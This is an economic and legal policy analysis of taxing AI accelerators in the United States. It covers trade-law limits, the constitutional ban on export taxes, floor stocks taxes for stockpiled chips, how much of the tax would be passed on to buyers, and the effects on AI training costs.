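In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the US tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum that President Trump had imposed under Section 232 in 2018, in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The panels did not accept that worldwide overcapacity in these metals amounted to an emergency in international relations. The chip tariff has a similar problem because it also rests on a finding about weak domestic industry. The government could cite its rivalry with China, a more serious conflict than a steel surplus, but the tariff also applies to H200 chips that pass through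 the United States on their way to Germany.

Losing such a case would have little effect on the United States in the short run. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so the US appeal of the metals rulings in January 2023 left those rulings without legal force. American courts also apply an act of Congress even when it conflicts with WTO rules.

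Other countries can still retaliate. In 2021 the European Union gave itself the power to retaliate when an opponent blocks a trade case by appealing. For the United States, then, the advantage of a lawful excise is mostly diplomatic. A smaller country that depends on exports would have stronger reasons to follow the rules.

### The ban on taxing exports

The Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court read this clause strictly in two cases from the 1990s.

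In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the Supreme Court held, by six votes to two, that Congress cannot tax goods in the course of export, even through a general tax that does not single out exports. The case concerned a federal tax that IBM had paid on foreign insurers' policies covering goods on their way to its subsidiaries abroad.

*United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) concerned a harbor charge of 0.125 percent of a cargo's value, which the government called a fee for using the ports. The Court unanimously disagreed, because a fee must match the services an exporter receives, and a cargo's value is a poor measure of the exporter's use of a port.

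The 15 percent that Nvidia and AMD agreed in 2025 to pay on sales to China would almost certainly fail this test if a court treated it as a charge on exports. The government might call the payments voluntary, but the Tax Policy Center doubts that they were optional if the companies could not get licenses without them. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent in return for his approval. The export-control statute also forbids fees for processing license applications.

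The government has a better argument for chips that went straight from Taiwan to China, since they were never exported from a state. The 2026 arrangement weakens that argument by sending chips through the United States, but it also replaces the payment with an import duty, which is due when the chip arrives, before export begins. A challenger could respond that the duty is in practice a tax on exports, because it is not refundable and the exemptions spare most American users. How a court would rule is uncertain, and Nvidia has little reason to sue a government that controls its licenses.

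A charge limited to the cost of testing would be easier to defend under the Constitution. The 25 percent duty is far above any such cost.

When a domestic excise comes due can determine whether it is valid for exported chips. In 1904 the Supreme Court upheld a manufacturing tax on cheese made for export, because the tax applied to all cheese of that kind before it left the factory. In 1923 it struck down a tax on the sale of baseballs and bats that the seller had handed to a carrier for shipment to Venezuela. Congress therefore cannot tax the sale of a chip that a designer ships from Arizona directly to a buyer in Mexico, but the $3,000 tax is valid if the designer sells the chip to a server maker in Texas, even if the server later goes to Germany.

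Trade law would allow Congress to refund the tax on that server but would not require it to. *Border Tax Adjustments*, a 1970 report by a GATT working party, describes the destination principle, under which a product bears the taxes of the country where it reaches consumers. The exporting country can remove its own tax, and the importing country can add one. A refund counts as a subsidy only if it exceeds the tax. A $4,000 refund on a chip taxed $3,000 would include a $1,000 subsidy.

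Refusing refunds for every country would be legally safer than refusing them only for China, but it would make American-made chips more expensive abroad.

### What the president can do alone

The table summarizes the main American powers that could apply to chips.

| Measure | Who can impose it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Section 232 tariff | President | Imports only, after the Commerce Department finds a threat to national security |
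| Section 301 tariff | US Trade Representative | Imports only, after an investigation of foreign trade practices |
| Section 122 tariff | President | 15 percent for 150 days |
| Section 338 tariff | President | 50 percent |
| Tariff under the emergency-powers law | Nobody, without a new law | The Supreme Court rejected these tariffs in 2026 |
| Excise on domestic and imported chips | Congress | No tax on exports, and the same rule in every state |

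Section 232 sets no maximum rate. In 1975 President Ford used it to raise fees on imported oil, and opponents argued that it allowed only direct limits such as quotas. In *FEA v. Algonquin* (1976), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the fees, but it called its decision limited and warned that the president could not take every action that might have a remote effect on imports. A tax on chips made and sold in Arizona would fall well outside the president's power under Section 232.

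The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) further restricted what presidents can tax without Congress. President Trump had imposed tariffs on most imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents "regulate" imports and exports in an emergency. Six of the nine justices held that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax. They observed, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates stock trading but cannot tax it. They also reasoned that if "regulate" included taxing, the law would let presidents tax exports, which the Constitution forbids.

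The decision left the chip tariff in place, because Section 232 explicitly refers to duties and requires an investigation first. But it weakens any claim that the power to license chip exports includes charging for the licenses. It also makes it very unlikely that a president could create a chip excise by declaring an emergency.

A chip excise would have to start as a bill in the House of Representatives, as the Constitution requires for revenue bills. Congress could let the Treasury adjust the rate each year, provided the law gave it clear guidance. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets a federal agency set the rate of a charge on telephone companies every quarter. The Constitution also requires excises to be uniform throughout the country, so Congress could not easily tax a chip more in Ohio than in a state with surplus electricity.

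### Chip terms in recent trade deals

The United States has promised several trading partners special treatment on chips, but these promises concern Section 232 tariffs. Morgan Lewis' *Section 232 Investigations Prompt Trade Negotiation* (2026) describes the terms for Taiwan, under which Taiwanese companies that build chip factories in the United States have been able to import set quantities free of these duties since January. According to the Commerce Department's fact sheet, the limit is 2.5 times a factory's planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times its capacity afterwards. A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. A May notice in the Federal Register put parts of the underlying memorandum into effect, but a broader trade agreement signed in February was not yet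 in force.

In November 2025 the United States promised South Korea terms for its chips no worse than those of any partner with at least as much chip trade, which seems to mean Taiwan. Even so, Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, reported in December that the Trump administration was threatening Samsung and SK hynix with higher tariffs unless they expanded production in the United States. The separate tariffs the government proposed in November leave out chips, even though the government named them as a leading case of Korean overproduction, according to 안 (2026), in *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*.

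The European Union's 2025 trade deal with the United States caps any Section 232 tariff on EU chips at 15 percent. The United States has also promised that Japanese chips will face a rate no higher than any other trading partner's.

None of these terms would prevent the United States from charging a 20 percent excise on domestic and imported chips alike. The president made the deals without a vote in Congress, so they could not override a later tax law. But Taiwan might reasonably complain that an excise took back much of what it had negotiated, since most of the taxed chips would at first come from Taiwan.

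An EU country could probably levy its own chip excise, but it could not set its own tariff because the EU sets tariffs for all its members. EU law allows national excises on goods such as electronics if they involve no border formalities between member states and do not favor domestic products. An exemption for particular companies might also count as illegal state aid. Sweden has taxed computers and other electronics by weight since 2017 because of the chemicals they contain, and it collects the tax from companies that make the goods or bring them into the country. A chip excise could work the same way, but a cloud company could avoid it by building its data center in a neighboring country.

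## Stockpiles, used chips and hardware already installed

A buyer who takes delivery of a chip before the excise begins never pays the tax on it, so buyers who hear that the tax is coming have a reason to buy early. The tax also leaves a large stock of untaxed chips in data centers, where they compete with taxed ones for years.

### How long it pays to hold an idle chip

Suppose a seller would add the full amount of a 25 percent tax to the price of a $30,000 chip. Buying before the tax starts saves $7,500. If the buyer has nowhere to run the chip yet, it loses value in storage as better chips come out. A loss of 3 percent of the original price per month, roughly the pace at which computing power has been getting cheaper, costs the buyer $900 a month. Interest at 8 percent a year adds $200 a month. Buying early therefore saves money if the chip is stored for less than about 6.8 months ($7,500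 divided by $1,100).

The table repeats the calculation for other rates of tax and of lost value.

| Monthly loss of value | 25 percent tax | 10 percent tax | 5 percent tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 15 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3 percent | 6.8 months | 2.7 months | 1.4 months |
| 5 percent | 4.4 months | 1.8 months | 0.9 months |

A buyer with spare power and space would install a chip instead of storing it. Customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an Nvidia H100 in mid-October, according to a transaction index in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That comes to about $2,000 a month before costs if the chip is always rented. Stockpiled chips would therefore mostly belong to buyers waiting for a building or a power connection.

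Scarce supply limits stockpiling more than the cost of storage does. Earlier in 2026, customers had booked all the rental capacity due to come online until August or September, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. When factories run at full capacity, one company can get its chips early only if another gets them late. An American tax might divert deliveries from Europe or Asia to the United States for a few months, but factories could not make many more chips. Sellers could also take part of the saving by raising prices before the tax starts. If Nvidia raised its price to $33,000, the early buyer would save $4,500 instead of $7,500.

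The shortage may be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in late November. A surplus would make stockpiling much easier.

The United States imported about $24 billion of processing units a month in the first half of 2026, based on Hsiao's import figures. For each month of imports at that pace that buyers moved ahead of a 25 percent tax, the government would lose up to $6 billion in revenue, or less if the tax covered only the accelerators inside the units.

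### Early buying before other taxes

Japan raised its national sales tax from 5 to 8 percent in April 2014. Retail sales in March were about 11 percent higher than a year earlier, and in April they were about 4 percent lower. Shoppers saved only 3 percent by buying early. The same saving would probably give chip buyers less reason to stockpile, because AI chips lose value faster in storage than goods such as washing machines.

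Companies also rushed to beat the American tariffs of 2025. Worldwide PC shipments rose 9.4 percent to 62.7 million in the first quarter as sellers hurried deliveries to the United States, according to figures from the research firm Canalys reported by TweakTown. De Soyres, Goernemann and Machol (2025) found in *Racing Against Tariffs*, a Federal Reserve note, that American imports of Taiwanese information technology products rose well above trend in March, just before the tariff announcement expected on April 2.

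The Kansas City Fed (2025) recommends looking for early buying in individual goods, since total imports can hide it. U.S. computer imports, for example, rose 65 percent in the first seven months of 2025, to $109.5 billion from $66.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a group that favors tariffs.

Early buying probably explains only part of that increase. When companies buy early, imports should fall afterwards, as imports of European chemicals did in April 2025, but imports of Taiwanese technology kept climbing. According to Apricitas' *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*, the government also exempted computers and their parts from tariffs, and these imports were then worth $34 billion a month. Demand for AI was growing quickly anyway. A Minneapolis Fed study reported by Fortune (2026) found that imports of AI-related products had grown 73 percent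 since 2023, compared with 3 percent for everything else.

Of the three sectors that the data firm CEIC compared, computers and electronics had by far the largest inventory build-up in early 2025, but also the steepest fall in inventories relative to sales. Companies stocked up, then quickly sold or installed the equipment. None of these figures separates out AI servers bought early to avoid a tariff.

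Importers have had a new reason to bring in servers quickly since August 2026, when Tom's Hardware reported that the government might end the data center exemption. The government has also begun to act against stockpiling in general. Packard (2026) objected in *The Trump Administration Takes Aim at Import Stockpiling* that such action would make American companies and consumers bear more of the burden of protectionism.

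### Starting without warning, or backdating

The surest way to prevent early buying is to give no notice. The president could do this with the January tariff, but Congress debates taxes in public. Congress could instead backdate the excise to the day a committee announced the bill. Sellers would then owe tax on chips they had already sold, and might have no right to collect it from their customers.

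Backdating also carries some legal risk. In 1994 the Supreme Court upheld a modestly retroactive change to the estate tax, but it left more doubt about wholly new taxes, such as a chip excise.

### Floor stocks taxes

Congress more often taxes the inventory. A floor stocks tax is a one-time excise on goods already in stock when a tax rises, according to the federal alcohol and tobacco tax bureau (TTB, 2009). It equals the difference between the old and new rates.

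In 2009 the federal tax on a pack of cigarettes rose from 39 cents to $1.0066. According to Troutman's *Congress Hikes Taxes for Tobacco Products*, President Obama signed the law on February 4 and the new rate began on April 1. Sellers had eight weeks to stock up, but a floor stocks tax on the packs they already held removed most of the benefit. A shop with 10,000 packs in stock on April 1 owed 61.66 cents on each, or $6,166, less a $500 credit that left the smallest sellers owing nothing.

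When the federal excise tax on tobacco rose, businesses had to count their own stock. They could count it at any time between March 26 and April 11 if they adjusted the figure to April 1, and they had until July 31 to pay, according to Convenience Store News' *Questions Answered in Federal Excise Tax Increase on Tobacco*. Counting accelerators should be easier, because each has a serial number and far fewer companies hold them.

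Congress has also used the method for a percentage tax on durable goods. When it raised the excise on trucks from 8 to 10 percent in 1956, dealers owed 2 percent of what they had paid for the trucks on their lots.

The floor stocks tax on tobacco covered only goods held for sale, so a smoker with ten cartons at home owed nothing. The same wording would exempt the largest chip stockpiles, because a cloud company with 50,000 chips in a warehouse holds them for its own use. The floor stocks tax on ozone-damaging chemicals also covered chemicals held for use in manufacturing. Similar wording for chips would cover a server maker's stock but still not the cloud company's.

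A chip excise should therefore tax every uninstalled chip that a business holds on the start date, for sale or for use. Owners might then plug chips in briefly to make them count as installed. Congress could prevent this by also taxing installed chips that were delivered after the bill's announcement, but that would raise again the legal doubts about backdating.

### Phased rates, contracts and refunds

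Phasing in the tax makes each rush to buy smaller. If the tax rose to 25 percent in five annual steps of 5 points, each step would save an early buyer $1,500 on the $30,000 chip, which would cover only about six weeks of storage. But the government would collect less in the first four years, and companies could still move planned purchases to an earlier year.

Congress can phase in a tax and also tax inventory at each step. It raised the cigarette tax on January 1 of 2000 and 2002 and charged a floor stocks tax both times, according to the ATF, which then administered the tax. West Virginia also charges a floor stocks tax whenever it raises its own cigarette tax, according to the West Virginia Tax Division's *Cigarette and Other Tobacco Products Excise Tax Increase FAQ*.

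Some companies will have agreed to a fixed price before they knew about the tax. When Congress created a 10 percent tax on luxury cars, boats, jewelry and furs in 1990, it exempted purchases under contracts already binding on September 30, about five weeks before the president signed the law. The early cutoff kept buyers from rushing to sign contracts after they learned the details.

Tax relief for existing contracts would cost the government much more for AI hardware, because large buyers commit to purchases years ahead. Exempting every existing contract could leave most of the market untaxed at first, and would favor companies big enough to place long-term orders. Congress could limit the relief to deliveries within, say, six months, and refuse it where the contract lets the seller add new taxes to the price.

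Repealing or cutting a tax creates the opposite problem. Buyers wait for the lower price, and dealers are stuck with goods on which the manufacturer has already paid the old tax. The 1965 act that repealed many excises let manufacturers claim refunds of the tax on goods that dealers still held, provided they had repaid the dealers or had their written consent. Congress also applied the lower car tax to purchases from mid-May, a month before the act became law, so that people would not delay buying cars during the debate. A chip excise would need similar refunds whenever its rate fell, since a cut from 25 to 10 percent would save $4,500 for anyone who waited.

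### How many chips are already installed

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Only 12 to 16 million of these H100-equivalents were probably running, because chips take three to six months to go from sale to use.

The total tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. A New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* gives a slower estimate, with the number of chips doubling about every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. If growth continues at these rates, 50 million to 60 million H100-equivalents would have been sold worldwide by the end of 2026. The American share, which a US tax would miss, is smaller.

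Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, but most of the computing power is so new that retirements should make little difference.

Estimates of how long these chips will stay in service differ. Epoch AI uses a typical life of three to six years. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* cites a Google architect's 2024 estimate of one to three years. It also reports that the investor Michael Burry accused cloud companies of overstating their profits by assuming five or six. The recent evidence favors the longer figures. CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the model's launch, and it rented out a batch of returned H100s at 95 percent of the original price.

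However, that evidence comes from a shortage. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that a data center with limited power may do better to replace working chips with new ones that earn several times as much from the same electricity. In its extreme case, the old chip earns less than it costs to power and cool. The H100 was far from that point in October, when it rented for $2.74 an hour. If the chip and its supporting equipment use 1.4 kilowatts, their electricity costs about 14 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

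The untaxed stock matters less the faster the industry grows. If total computing power kept tripling each year, the chips installed before the tax would supply a third of it after one year and a ninth after two. At 50 percent annual growth, they would still supply about 44 percent after two years. A tax that slowed purchases would therefore prolong the advantage of companies that bought early.

### Used chips and new competitors

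Used chips are substitutes for new ones, so a tax on new chips raises the value of used chips. Suppose a used chip sells for $18,000 when a new one costs $30,000. If the tax raises the new chip's price to $37,500 and buyers still value the used chip at 60 percent of a new one, the used chip's price rises to $22,500, giving its owner a $4,500 windfall.

Old chips have gained value when new ones were hard to get. According to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*, used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024, when the retail price was $25,000 to $40,000, though used prices fell sharply once supply recovered. 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) reported that the rent on an H100 rose 22 percent in a month to $3.28 an hour in September 2026, apparently because companies could not get enough newer chips. By November the rent was up nearly 60 percent in a year, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬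 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), which noted that tight credit might be part of the reason. A tax would raise the value of old chips only to the extent that it raised the price of new ones.

Most of the gain to owners of untaxed chips would go to a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A new company that needed 10,000 chips would pay $375 million, while a competitor that had bought the same chips a month earlier, before the tax, would have paid $300 million. Renting might not help the new company, because cloud companies could base their rents on the price of taxed chips even for hardware they had bought untaxed.

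The large companies would not benefit overall from the tax if they kept expanding quickly, since they are also the biggest buyers of new chips. A company that triples its computing power in a year buys twice as much as it already has, and would owe tax on all the new chips.

### Resales, leases, repairs and used imports

A tax on the first sale or use should not apply to later sales. Taxing every resale would tax the same chip several times and discourage owners from selling to someone who could use it better. The law also needs a rule for leases signed before the tax takes effect that continue after that date. The medical device tax exempted payments on leases signed before March 30, 2010, the day the president signed the tax into law. For chips, the delivery date would be a better test, because a long lease may cover hardware that nobody has made yet.

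A percentage tax causes little trouble when a chip fails under warranty, since the customer usually pays nothing for the replacement. A fixed charge per chip would tax the customer twice unless the law gave a credit for the broken one. Rebuilding is harder to classify. In 1939 a federal appeals court held that a company that rebuilt worn connecting rods for car engines was manufacturing them and owed the tax. A refurbisher that puts an old processor on a new board might face the same argument.

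Used chips from abroad should be taxable when they first enter the country. Otherwise, a company could avoid the tax by running new chips in Malaysia for a month and then bringing them to Texas as used goods. Valuing used chips could be difficult. Laurent's *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) found refurbished A100s at about $7,800 and cited a Reddit commenter who put used ones at $2,000 to $4,000. A 25 percent tax on an A100 could therefore range from $500 to $1,950. Trading partners might also complain that an imported used chip is taxed while an identical one already in Texas is not. The United States could answer that the tax applies to the first American sale or use of any chip, and that the chip in Texas was first sold or used in the country before the tax began.

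### An annual tax on chips in service

An annual tax would apply directly to chips already installed. The owner would pay about $1,740 at the start of each year for five years to match a one-time charge of $7,500, at 8 percent interest. A company would gain nothing by buying before the tax took effect, because it would owe the same yearly amount either way. Companies with old chips would no longer have a tax advantage over newcomers.

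To tax chip owners annually, the government would have to find and count every chip each year. The United States already has an annual tax on heavy trucks, of up to $550, and states check that owners have paid it before registering the truck. No similar register exists for AI chips, and chip owners outnumber the designers and importers who would pay most of an excise.

A flat annual charge would also take a larger share of the value of old hardware. Each year it would equal 22 percent of the value of a $7,800 refurbished A100, and the owner of a chip that ran for nine years would pay more than twice the one-time tax, so owners would retire chips sooner. A charge set as a percentage of a chip's current value would fall as the chip lost value, but it would require a new estimate for every model each year.

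Congress could instead combine the two taxes for a few years. The excise would apply once to each new chip, and owners of chips bought before the start date would pay the annual charge until those chips were five years old. An owner would make four payments on a chip that was one year old at the start, but only one on a chip that was four years old. The government would need a full count of existing chips at the start, but the annual charge would end after five years.

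## Who bears the tax and what it adds to training costs

A designer that owes $7,500 in tax on a $30,000 chip can raise its price, accept a smaller profit or press its suppliers to charge less. The more it raises the price, the more the tax adds to the cost of training a model.

### The pass-through formula

In a competitive market, where no single seller can influence the price, the formula for a small tax is:

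pass-through = S ÷ (S + D)

S is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price rises 1 percent. D is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases for the same price rise. If S is 3 and D is 1, buyers pay 75 cents of each dollar of tax, because the side that is less able to adjust to a price change pays more.

Weyl and Fabinger (2013), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, extended the theory to sellers with market power. In simplified notation, their formula for a small fixed tax is:

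pass-through = 1 ÷ [1 + (D − θ) ÷ S + θ ÷ M + θ ÷ C]

- **D** is still the elasticity of demand.
- **S** now describes costs. It is the percentage rise in output that raises marginal cost by 1 percent.
- **θ** (theta) is market power, from 0 under perfect competition to 1 for a monopoly. If a few identical companies each choose how much to produce, it is 1 divided by their number.
- **M** describes the curve of demand. Selling one more unit lowers the price on every unit, which benefits buyers. M is the percentage rise in output that raises this benefit by 1 percent.
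- **C** is the percentage rise in output that raises θ by 1 percent. If market power stays constant, the last term disappears.

When θ is zero, the formula reduces to the competitive one.

### Three cases

Suppose a chip costs $7,500 to make and sells for $30,000.

If supply is fixed, S is zero and so is pass-through. Buyers will take all the available chips at $30,000 but not at a higher price, so the seller bears the whole tax.

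If a monopolist faces linear demand, meaning that each $1,000 added to the price loses the same number of sales, M is 1. If marginal cost is also constant, pass-through is one half, so a fixed tax of $7,500 raises the price by $3,750, to $33,750.

The third case is a monopolist facing constant-elasticity demand, where a 1 percent price rise always reduces sales by the same percentage, D. Pass-through is then D ÷ (D − 1), which is more than 1. Profit is highest at a gross margin of 1 ÷ D, so a margin of 75 percent implies an elasticity of 1.33 and a pass-through of 4. The $7,500 tax would double the price to $60,000. That is hard to believe for AI chips, since many buyers would switch to other chips or run out of money well before the price got that high.

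A percentage tax raises a monopolist's price by much less than a fixed one.

| Market | Buyer's price with a fixed $7,500 tax | Buyer's price with a 25 percent tax |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed supply | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Monopolist, linear demand | $33,750 | $30,938 |
| Monopolist, constant-elasticity demand | $60,000 | $37,500 |

Buyers pay about 15 percent of the percentage tax if demand is linear and all of it if demand has constant elasticity. Nobody has measured the shape of demand for AI accelerators at prices 25 percent above today's.

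### Nvidia's margins and the chip shortage

NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so it could absorb a 25 percent tax and remain very profitable, but it might choose to pass the tax on to buyers instead.

Nvidia's recent response to higher costs may indicate how it would respond to a tax. In August, it lowered its expected margin for the next year to 72 to 73 percent after absorbing cost increases (Moriarty, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*, 2026). In November, it forecast 71 to 72 percent for the current quarter (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

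Nvidia's margin can fall even if it passes a cost increase on to customers in full, because the same profit is a smaller share of a higher price. For every $100 of sales in the October quarter, its costs were $25.20. A margin of 71.5 percent could mean that costs had risen 13 percent and Nvidia had absorbed the increase, or that costs had risen 18 percent and it had added every dollar of the increase to its prices. The second explanation fits better with the price rises of over 15 percent that customers expect on many Nvidia servers in early 2027. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, also reports that rising costs led the company to revise its pricing strategy for the next fiscal year.

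Higher memory costs, however, affect buyers everywhere, while an American tax would affect only American buyers. The tax would come closest to the fixed-supply case in the short run, because foundries and memory makers cannot quickly add capacity. Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers also rose in one quarter from $279 billion to $390 billion, and the new total is about 13 times the cost of the products it sold that quarter. With so many parts on order, it would probably rather cut its price than leave chips unsold.

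Even if the world supply of chips is fixed, the American supply can fall, because sellers can send chips elsewhere. Suppose American buyers take 70 percent of the world's AI chips, and buyers everywhere respond equally to price. A $3,000 American tax would then lower the price before tax from $30,000 to about $27,900. Foreign buyers would pay that price and American buyers would pay $30,900, so pass-through in the United States would be 30 percent. The smaller the American share of the market, the more American buyers would pay.

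Pass-through could be higher if Nvidia has been charging less than buyers would pay, perhaps to keep them loyal. Buyers might accept a tax as a reason for raising prices. Contracts that let sellers add new taxes to the price would also put the whole cost on buyers until the two sides renegotiated.

In the long run, factories can expand, so market power and the shape of demand matter more. Competition from custom chips reduces Nvidia's market power. If identical sellers face linear demand and have constant costs, two sellers would pass on 67 percent of a fixed tax and four would pass on 80 percent. But if custom chips bear a lower tax, as they probably would under a percentage tax, Nvidia would lose customers by raising its price and might absorb more of the tax. A reasonable guess is that buyers would pay between half and all of the tax. Studies of the 1965 excise cuts, which found that most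 manufacturers passed on the full saving, suggest the upper part of that range.

Nvidia would share the sellers' portion of the tax with its suppliers. TSMC and the memory makers also earn high profits, and they might have to lower their prices if the tax reduced orders. Part of an American tax could therefore fall on shareholders in Taiwan and South Korea.

### Who paid the American tariffs

Economists have studied who paid the tariffs that the United States imposed in 2018 and 2019. In 2019 Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein used monthly customs data to compare prices of goods that faced new tariffs with prices of goods that did not. They found that foreign sellers had barely lowered their prices, so American importers paid almost the whole tariff. Pablo Fajgelbaum and colleagues used a similar design in 2020 and found that American buyers of imports paid the whole tariff,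 at a cost of $51 billion.

In 2021 Alberto Cavallo and colleagues used the government's survey of import prices and found that a 20 percent tariff raised the total price importers paid by nearly 19 percent. Prices in shops rose much less, which suggests that retailers gave up some profit.

Steel and washing machines differed from the average. Amiti and her co-authors found that foreign steelmakers absorbed about half of the tariff after a year. Aaron Flaaen, Ali Hortaçsu and Felix Tintelnot compared price changes for washing machines with those for other appliances. Washer prices rose by nearly 12 percent, and so did prices of dryers, which faced no tariff but are often sold with washers. When dryers and American brands are included, consumers paid more than the tariff. Like the AI chip market, the washer market is dominated by a few large companies.

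The 2025 tariffs gave similar results at the border. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that American buyers bore 94 percent of the cost from January to August and 86 percent in November. The Kiel Institute, a German research center, estimated the American share at 96 percent from more than 25 million shipment records. Cavallo and two colleagues tracked daily prices at large retailers and found that they rose by a fifth to a quarter of the tariff rate. Retail prices also cover rent, wages and other costs that the tariff did not raise.

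These studies suggest that zero pass-through is unlikely, but they probably overstate how much of the tax buyers of AI chips would bear during a shortage. Makers of most goods could find other customers or cut production. That is harder for AI chip makers because the United States is the largest market for their chips and they have already ordered the parts. The government also exempted most computers from the 2025 tariffs, so the results from those tariffs are weak evidence about AI hardware.

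### From the chip to the training run

The effect on the cost of a training run is a simple product:

added cost = chip share of cost × tax rate × pass-through

If chips make up 30 percent of the cost of training, a 25 percent tax raises that cost by 7.5 percent if sellers pass the full tax on to buyers, and by 3.75 percent if they pass on half. On a $1 billion project, that is $75 million or $37.5 million.

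*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed breakdown of these costs, though it ends with models from 2023. It covers 41 models, each among the ten that used the most training computation when it came out. For each final training run, it counts as hardware cost only the value that the hardware lost while in use. On average, accelerators made up 44 percent of the cost of hardware and energy, other server parts 29 percent, networking 17 percent and energy 9 percent. A 25 percent tax on accelerators, passed on in full to buyers, would have added 11 percent to that cost.

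The tax adds a smaller percentage to the total cost when staff and experiments are included. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Hardware accounted for 47 to 64 percent, staff for 29 to 49 percent and energy for 2 to 6 percent. If accelerators were about half of the hardware cost, as in the larger sample, they were 23 to 31 percent of the total, and the tax would have added about 6 to 8 percent to that total.

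The cash needed at the start is much larger than these figures. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, while the hardware cost $800 million to buy. The run cost much less than the hardware because the hardware remained useful afterwards. The tax would have added about $4.4 million to the cost of the run, but the hardware's owner would have had to pay nearly $100 million in extra chip costs before the run began.

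Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Epoch AI also found that final training runs are only a small share of what OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax spend on computing for research. For these developers, most of the tax on research computing would therefore fall on experiments and other development work.

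The share spent on chips has probably not changed much. GPUs make up about 51 percent of the estimated price of an Nvidia Rubin rack, and servers make up 52 to 61 percent of data center spending. Accelerators are therefore 27 to 31 percent of the cost of a data center, close to the 30 percent in the example. The share would be lower for a whole development project, which includes salaries, and higher if the cost of the building were left out.

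For the largest developers, the added cost is small compared with the growth in their budgets. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year. At that pace, spending rises by 7.5 percent in less than three weeks.

### Cloud renters, universities and startups

A company that rents chips pays the tax gradually. Over four years of constant use, the $7,500 tax comes to about 21 cents an hour, or 8 percent of October's $2.74 rental price for an H100.

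Rents would probably not jump by that amount on the first day, because data centers would still contain the same number of chips. Rents would rise over the following months if the tax led cloud companies to buy fewer new chips. Customers with fixed-price contracts would pay nothing more until they renewed.

Universities would find the tax harder to absorb. Suppose a laboratory has a $3 million grant, and each $30,000 chip needs another $30,000 of servers and networking. The laboratory can buy 50 chips without the tax, but only 44 if the tax raises the price of each chip by $7,500. It would then have to do less research or find another grant.

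Income tax rules widen the gap between profitable companies and other buyers. A profitable American company can usually deduct the full cost of new equipment, including any excise in the price, in the first year of use. At the 21 percent federal rate, the deduction reduces the cost of a $7,500 excise to $5,925. A university that pays no income tax bears the full $7,500. A startup with losses may not benefit from the deduction for years, or ever.

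Startups have less power than larger companies to negotiate discounts and less cash to cover a large purchase. CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout* warned that a 100 percent chip tariff could raise server costs by as much as 75 percent and price smaller companies out of frontier AI. If costs scale proportionally, a 25 percent tariff would raise them by up to about 19 percent. That would be a serious cost for a company buying its own servers, but most startups rent servers instead.

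The January 2026 tariff has exemptions for startups, research and the public sector. An excise without them would burden buyers with small budgets the most, relative to their means.

### CCIA's estimate of $900 billion at risk

The most prominent estimate of a broad chip tariff's effects comes from CCIA, a trade group whose members would pay much of the tariff. In October 2026, CCIA calculated that a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers would be equivalent to a 15.6 percent tax on building data centers. It estimated that the tariff would put 474,000 jobs at risk, along with about $900 billion of investment from 2027 to 2031, or $180 billion a year.

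The method comes from CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), published in June. It multiplies the 78 percent of data center spending that goes on computing equipment by the 80 percent of that equipment that is imported and by the 25 percent tariff. CCIA assumes that sellers pass on nearly all of the tariff. It then estimates how much investment companies would cancel, delay or move abroad:

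| Type of investor | Share of planned investment | Share of it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies using their own money | 60% | 10% |
| Independent developers and AI cloud companies | 30% | 40% |
| Other companies and shared data centers | 10% | 20% |

The weighted average effective tax rate is 20 percent. In June, CCIA applied this rate to $2.25 trillion of planned spending and estimated that $450 billion was at risk. Its October figure is twice as large because it used a larger investment plan, which must be about $4.5 trillion if the rate is still 20 percent.

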